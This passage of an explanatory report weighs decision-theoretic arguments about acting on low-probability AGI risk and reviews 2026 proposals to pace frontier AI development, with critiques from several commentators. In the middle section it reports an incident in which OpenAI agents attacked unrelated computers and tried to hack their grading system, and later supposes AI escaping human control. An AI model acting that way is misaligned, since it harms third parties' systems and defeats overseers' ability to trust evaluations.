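Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) shows a problem with using a threshold. Someone who is certain to get a benefit could exchange it for a very slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger one, which seems like an improvement, and then repeat the process. After enough exchanges, they would have a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. To avoid that result, they must reject at least one exchange, even though each one seems like an improvement.

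Deciding whether a 10 percent chance of AGI calls for action doesn't require settling this dispute. If AGI would have a 5 percent chance of causing disaster, a 10 percent chance of AGI means a one in 200 chance of disaster, and a 1 percent chance of AGI means one in 2,000. Both are well above even Buffon's threshold, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. The calculation also counts only people alive today, so the stakes are of an ordinary kind.

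A critic of *AI Risk timelines* put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 0.01 percent, which is closer to a Pascal's mugging. If AGI carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the risk would be below one in 200,000. Buffon would ignore that risk, though Monton would not. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that society can ignore a global catastrophe only if its probability is below about one in a million, so he would probably still want some spending at one in 200,000. But to justify its cost, a $10 billion programme would have to remove about a quarter of the risk, which is far more than anyone can promise.

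An estimate that low is also hard to defend once the critic allows for even a small chance of being wrong. Thorstad would object, correctly, that the same allowance could raise the probability of almost anything. But it deserves more weight where well-informed people disagree, as they do about AGI, than where hardly anyone takes a claim seriously.

Individual decisions resemble Pascal's mugging more than government decisions do. If the chance of AGI is 1 percent and a project removes a thousandth of the risk, the chance that the project prevents a disaster is one in two million. A single donor's share of that chance is smaller still. Many people accept similar odds when they vote, but someone who rejects such gambles could consistently support public spending on AI safety while giving their own money to a hospital.

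### Other uses for the money

The AI researcher who challenged Chappell also objected that extra money may achieve little, because companies, universities and governments already study AI safety, and that nobody can test the safety of a machine that doesn't exist. This objection would apply even if the chance were 1 percent.

Amodei similarly argues that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers of that year's models would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He thinks this has changed. His September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, although AGI may go wrong in ways that today's agents don't.

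It remains hard to say how much any project reduces the risk. A commenter on *Pascal's mugging and abandoning credences*, a forum discussion, recommends a method from the charity evaluator GiveWell for estimates as rough as these. Suppose most projects do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation for a new project gives 100, with an error of 10. The best combined estimate is:

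1 + (100 − 1) × 1² / (1² + 10²) ≈ 2

After this correction, the project looks only twice as good as average. That is a reason to distrust any claim that a particular AI safety project is thousands of times better than other uses of the money. The correction matters less for governments, which can fund many different projects and drop those that fail.

Thorstad has also questioned the enormous figures that result from counting future generations. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk raises it to v/r. The gain is v, the value of one century, because humanity would face the same risk again from the next century on. Counting the whole future therefore adds much less than people often assume, unless the risk will fall permanently once humanity has survived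 the arrival of AGI.

### Preparing for early or late arrival

Anyone who decides to prepare has to choose which futures to prepare for, and a year of work done now is likely to make more difference if AGI comes early. If it comes in 2028, only people already working on the problem, or about to start, can help. If it comes in 2045, many more people will have joined them, and they will know much more about the systems they have to control.

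The value of the work in each case is the probability of that case, times the chance of disaster in it, times the share of that risk the work removes. Suppose that AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving late, that the chance of disaster would then be 4 percent, and that a project would remove 0.1 percent of that risk. If AGI arrived early, the chance of disaster would be 10 percent, and a similar project would remove 1 percent of it.

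| Chance of early arrival | Risk removed by preparing for early arrival | Risk removed by preparing for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 2.4% | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 42,000 |

With these invented numbers, early arrival deserves priority if its chance is above 2.4 percent. The 1 percent is the most doubtful input. If three years is too short to make AGI any safer, work aimed at early arrival achieves nothing, and it is better to work on late arrival, even though more people will be working on it.

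Some measures would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2045, such as outside evaluators inside AI companies, a duty to report incidents and better protection against theft. The value of others depends on the date. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish before 2030, and a new international agency could take just as long to set up. Stopping the largest training runs now makes sense mainly if AGI is close. Spending a foundation's whole endowment by 2029 would be wise if AGI came that year but a serious mistake if it came twenty years later.

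### False alarms and waiting for evidence

Warnings about early AGI will probably look mistaken even if they are justified. If the chance of AGI by 2029 is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the date will pass without it, and people may then ignore the next warning. Hospitals admit patients with chest pain even though most turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. But those patients know why the doctors are being careful. Campaigners can protect their credibility in the same way by giving the probability along with the date, and by favouring measures that would be worth having even if AGI came late.

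Another argument is for waiting, since by the end of 2027 everyone will know more about whether AI can take over its own research. Whether waiting is wise depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose AGI by the end of 2029 would cause an expected loss of 1,000 units. A slowdown would halve that loss but cause a loss of 50 units itself, and developing the means to slow down, such as laws and inspection methods, would cause a loss of 1 unit. Suppose also that clear warning signs would appear within a year in 80 percent of cases where AGI is coming by the end of 2029, and in 5 percent of cases where it isn't. The table compares each plan with doing nothing.

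| Plan | Net benefit if AGI by 2029 has a 10% chance | Net benefit if it has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 0 | −45 |
| Develop the means now, slow down only if the signs appear | +33 | +0.1 |

In the example, waiting is better than slowing down immediately at either probability, but only if someone has already prepared to act on the warning signs. The example also assumes that the signs come early enough. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a year may be too long to wait. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast may already be one of the signs.

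### The proposals of 2026

The July statement by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, closely resembles the second plan, because the signatories asked for tools to slow AI development rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to control the pace of the whole industry. They wanted the work on these tools to be international, and one signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing them before the government became involved.

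Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds a political reason to begin early. He expects governments to try to slow AI once its speed alarms them, and fears they will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. Pacing means adjusting the speed of development as the risks become clearer. Leicht prefers it to a pause, which he thinks would leave the world in a worse position when development resumed.

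Amodei's November plan goes further, because it would bind companies by law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or began using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine these models, and the government could block their training or release.
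3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and moved the training of its next model from November to January. In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He also rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In September he had written that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

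Some critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days at first, which by the same arithmetic would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he asked for. The real delay would be shorter, since a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

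In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. But he supports two of Amodei's conditions: that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The opposite criticism is that the plan would mainly benefit Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small custom models could not. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to limit the speed of, and was preparing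 to sell shares to the public.

The strength of the charge depends on the details of the law. Amodei proposes rules that apply only to frontier models, which would spare small firms most of the costs but not a new company trying to reach the frontier. A waiting period would hurt the leader, because competitors could catch up while it waited, but a limit on the whole industry's pace might keep every company in its current place. Amodei's conditions on state laws and lawsuits also count against the charge, since a company trying to capture its regulators would usually want protection from both.

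*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Other AI leaders were more receptive to the general idea. On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

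Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but a policy expert told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. If a law can't pass until the next president takes office in January 2029, it will come more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, but about two decades before the median LEAP expert expects AGI.
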